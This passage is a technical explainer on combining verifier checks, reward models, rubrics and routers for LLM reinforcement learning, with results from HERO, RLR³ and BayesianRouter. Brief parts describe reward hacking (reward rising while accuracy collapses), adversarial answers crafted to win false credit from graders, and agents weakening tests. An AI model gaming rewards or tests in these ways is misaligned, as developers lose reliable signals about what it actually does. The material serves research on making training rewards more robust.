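Adding the gated score raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's average over five benchmarks from 53.7 to 59.0. The 8-billion-parameter policy gained only 0.9 points, and the 30-billion-parameter policy 1.4.

Coding systems use similar gates. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), Posterior-GRPO rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code runs correctly.

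A strict gate gives no reward when the checker wrongly rejects a correct answer. For example, if the checker accepts only "12.5 ml", the correct answer "two and a half 5 ml spoonfuls" earns nothing. The gate also gives no signal when every rollout fails, which is common on hard problems.

### Ranking answers on both sides of the gate

HERO, the method of Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, keeps the gate but also ranks the answers that the checker rejects. It works in three steps:

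1. The checker divides the rollouts for a prompt into accepted and rejected answers.
2. Within each set, the reward model's scores are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the rescaled score s.
3. A rejected answer earns −α + 2αs, and an accepted one earns 1 − β + 2βs.

When α and β are both 0.05, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. Every rejected answer therefore gets a lower reward than every accepted one, however highly the reward model scores it.

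The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 2,000 mathematics problems that were all easy for the checker to verify, all hard, or half of each. The table shows average accuracy on four easy-to-verify and two hard-to-verify test sets.

| Training problems | Test sets | Reward model (%) | Checker (%) | HERO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to verify | Hard | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
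| Hard to verify | Easy | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every row. Adding the two scores together worked much less well: with three different weights, the sum scored between 55.9% and 58.7% on the easy test sets, about the same as the checker alone. Most of HERO's benefit came from ranking the answers the checker rejected, some of which were correct. Using a reward model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion made little difference.

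HERO also had the highest averages with a weaker starting model, OctoThinker-8B. On the easy test sets, its lead over the better of the two single rewards was larger after training on hard-to-verify problems (5.6 points) than after training on easy-to-verify ones (2.0 points). With Qwen3-4B-Base, the lead was smaller after training on hard-to-verify problems (1.7 points, compared with 3.7).

The narrow bands don't always limit the reward model's influence. If the checker rejects all four rollouts in a group, their rewards might be −0.05, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.05. GRPO's rescaling turns these into advantages of about −1.3, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.3, so the reward model determines the whole update.

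Some reward hacking remains possible. When the reward model alone scored hard-to-verify problems, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, while the reward kept rising.

### Dividing one rubric between programs and graders

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of scoring within a single rubric. Its method, RLR³, trains models to answer questions about images. When a language model writes the rubric, it marks each criterion as verifiable or not.

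For a photograph of a medicine label, one criterion might be that the answer gives a volume of 12.5 ml. A language model extracts the volume from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the target. Another criterion might be that the answer explains how to read the label. A program can't check this, so a grader scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on that criterion. In the data used to train the grader, about 61% of the criteria were verifiable.

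The researchers withhold some information from the models that do the scoring. The model that extracts the volume isn't given the target, because it might copy the target instead of reading the policy's answer. Neither that model nor the grader is given the image, because they might work out the correct answer themselves and credit the policy with it.

The rubric also classes each criterion as essential or additional. If an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, its whole reward is 0. Otherwise, its reward is the weighted sum of its scores on all the criteria.

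With Qwen3-VL-30B as the policy, RLR³ beat training with a reward for the final answer alone on all three training sets, by 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points on average over 15 benchmarks. On the third set, it scored higher on nine benchmarks and lower on six. The researchers chose the best checkpoint for each method by its scores on these same benchmarks, so the absolute scores are probably a little high.

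They also tested the scoring on 1,000 answers designed to cause false positives. The table shows how often each version gave undeserved credit.

| Version | No final answer (%) | Deliberate attack (%) | Accuracy on normal answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 11.5 | 18.0 | 95.0 |
| Without the program check | 15.1 | 21.2 | 95.3 |
| With targets and images visible | 15.7 | 22.4 | 94.6 |

The program check hardly changed accuracy on normal answers, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed its benefit. Even with the check, the verifiable criteria had a false-positive rate of 21.4% under deliberate attack, compared with 13.7% for the graded criteria. The program compares values exactly, but a language model still supplies the value to compare, and an attacker can mislead that model.

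### Choosing a reward model for each pair

Reward models also have different strengths, and a router can choose among them. PAJAMA sends uncertain pairs to a grader, and MiCRo weights several heads of one reward model. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) introduces BayesianRouter, which chooses one of several separate reward models for each pair of answers.

The router learns in two stages. Before policy training, Wu and Lu ran four small reward models on 50,402 pairs with human labels and recorded which models chose the preferred answer. A small language model turns each pair into a vector h, and each reward model has its own vector w. When one reward model is right about a pair and another is wrong, a Bradley-Terry loss raises the correct model's score, w · h.

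During policy training, the router represents uncertainty about each w with a Gaussian distribution centred on the value from the first stage. For every new pair, it samples a w for each reward model and uses the reward model with the highest w · h. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, keeps testing reward models whose value is unclear. If one reward model's estimated score is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05 and another's is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the router picks the second about 31% of the time.

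The chosen reward model labels the pair, DPO updates the policy, and the router updates its estimate for that reward model. The first three rows of the table give win rates against the policy before DPO, and the last two give accuracy.

| Test | Best single reward model (%) | Majority vote of four (%) | BayesianRouter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 61.9 | 60.8 | 63.2 |
| MT-Bench | 56.3 | 53.8 | 58.8 |
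| Arena-Hard | 64.8 | 63.4 | 66.2 |
| GSM8K | 74.5 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | 57.0 | 56.7 | 57.4 |

The router beat the best single reward model by 0.4 to 2.5 points and the majority vote by 0.7 to 5.0. The 2.5-point gain is the least certain because it was on MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts, so it amounts to a difference of two prompts. Even so, a developer would not usually know in advance which single reward model was best, and the best one was different for GSM8K.

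The feedback in the second stage is open to question because a reward model can get credit for agreeing with what the policy has already learned, even if that is wrong. The router gives a reward model more credit when the DPO loss on its pair is low compared with the rest of the batch, and the loss is low when the policy has already moved towards the answer that the reward model chose.

Wu and Lu checked the router's choices on 2,939 pairs with human labels. The full router led to the correct label 88.2% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the first stage alone and 87.7% for the best single reward model. The first stage helped much more on pairs similar to its training data, where it reached 90.3%, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. Routing therefore helps most when a developer has labelled pairs close to the intended task.

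Routing calls one reward model per pair instead of the four calls needed for a four-model vote. In Wu and Lu's timing test, the router was faster than voting and slower than the fastest single reward model. But routing's first stage runs every reward model on every labelled pair, which takes about 200,000 calls. The chat run used about 80,000 pairs, so routing took roughly 280,000 calls in total, while voting would have taken 320,000. Most of the saving comes when developers reuse the router in later runs.

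Wu and Lu tested the router only with DPO, which uses only the ranking of two answers, not the difference between their scores. With GRPO, one reward model would have to score the whole group of answers, because scores from different reward models are not comparable.

### Reward mixes that developers have described

Developers have described both simple and mixed rewards for mathematics. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's training used rules to reward correct answers and the required format. Training for the Qwen2.5-Math models combined a right-or-wrong reward with the score of a trained reward model.

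The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes evaluating a coding agent with a mixture of rules and model-based evaluation. The agent earns partial credit for passing some tests, so a failed attempt can still provide a training signal. The rules also penalise inefficient or abnormal behaviour even when the agent completes the task, and are meant to stop it from weakening the tests.

The writing and safety examples here come from research systems. Writing-Zero, as Chen, Han and colleagues describe it, uses a model that compares two texts according to written principles. Rubicon has a library of more than 10,000 criteria, some of which can veto an answer.

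Safety rewards have to discourage both harmful answers and needless refusals. *RUBAS* (2026) describes a rule-based reward for agents that does this by multiplying component scores. On a harmful request, the agent earns a reward only if it refuses and calls no tools, so it earns 0 if it refuses in words but still carries out the request. On a harmless request, it must use a tool to earn any reward.

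*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses separate scores instead. On a sensitive request, a safe answer gets 0.5 and an answer that complies gets 1.0. If an unsafe answer can still get the score for complying, its total would be 1.0 when the two scores are added, twice that of a safe refusal. The syrup example has the same problem, with style in place of compliance.

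### What combining costs

Every added component needs computing power and maintenance. LongTraceRL's extra score takes little computing power because a program only has to look for names. RLR³ needs rubrics from frontier models, programs for several types of value and a specially trained grader. That training raised the share of criteria the grader scored correctly from 71.7% to 95.0%. A router reduces the number of calls to reward models but not the memory they take up, since every model has to be ready for use. When Wu and Lu expanded their pool to eight reward models, these took up seven of the eight graphics cards and left one for training the policy.

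Combining rewards also adds settings that developers have to tune. In HERO, narrow bands worked best for problems that are easy to verify, and wider bands helped when the training set included problems that are harder to verify. If a run goes badly, the cause could be the checker, the reward model or the way the system combines their scores, so it helps to log each score separately.

Adding reward models gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent, because they often make the same mistakes. If two reward models each accept 10% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, requiring both to accept an answer reduces the rate to 1%. If they accept the same wrong answers, the rate stays at 10%.

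In Wu and Lu's results, four reward models were each right on between 77.6% and 87.7% of 2,939 labelled pairs. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 93% of pairs, but it was right on only 85.6%, less often than the best model alone. Graders can also favour answers from their own model family even when the criteria are fully objective. In a study that Chen, Han and colleagues cite, graders wrongly passed such answers at rates of up to 50%.
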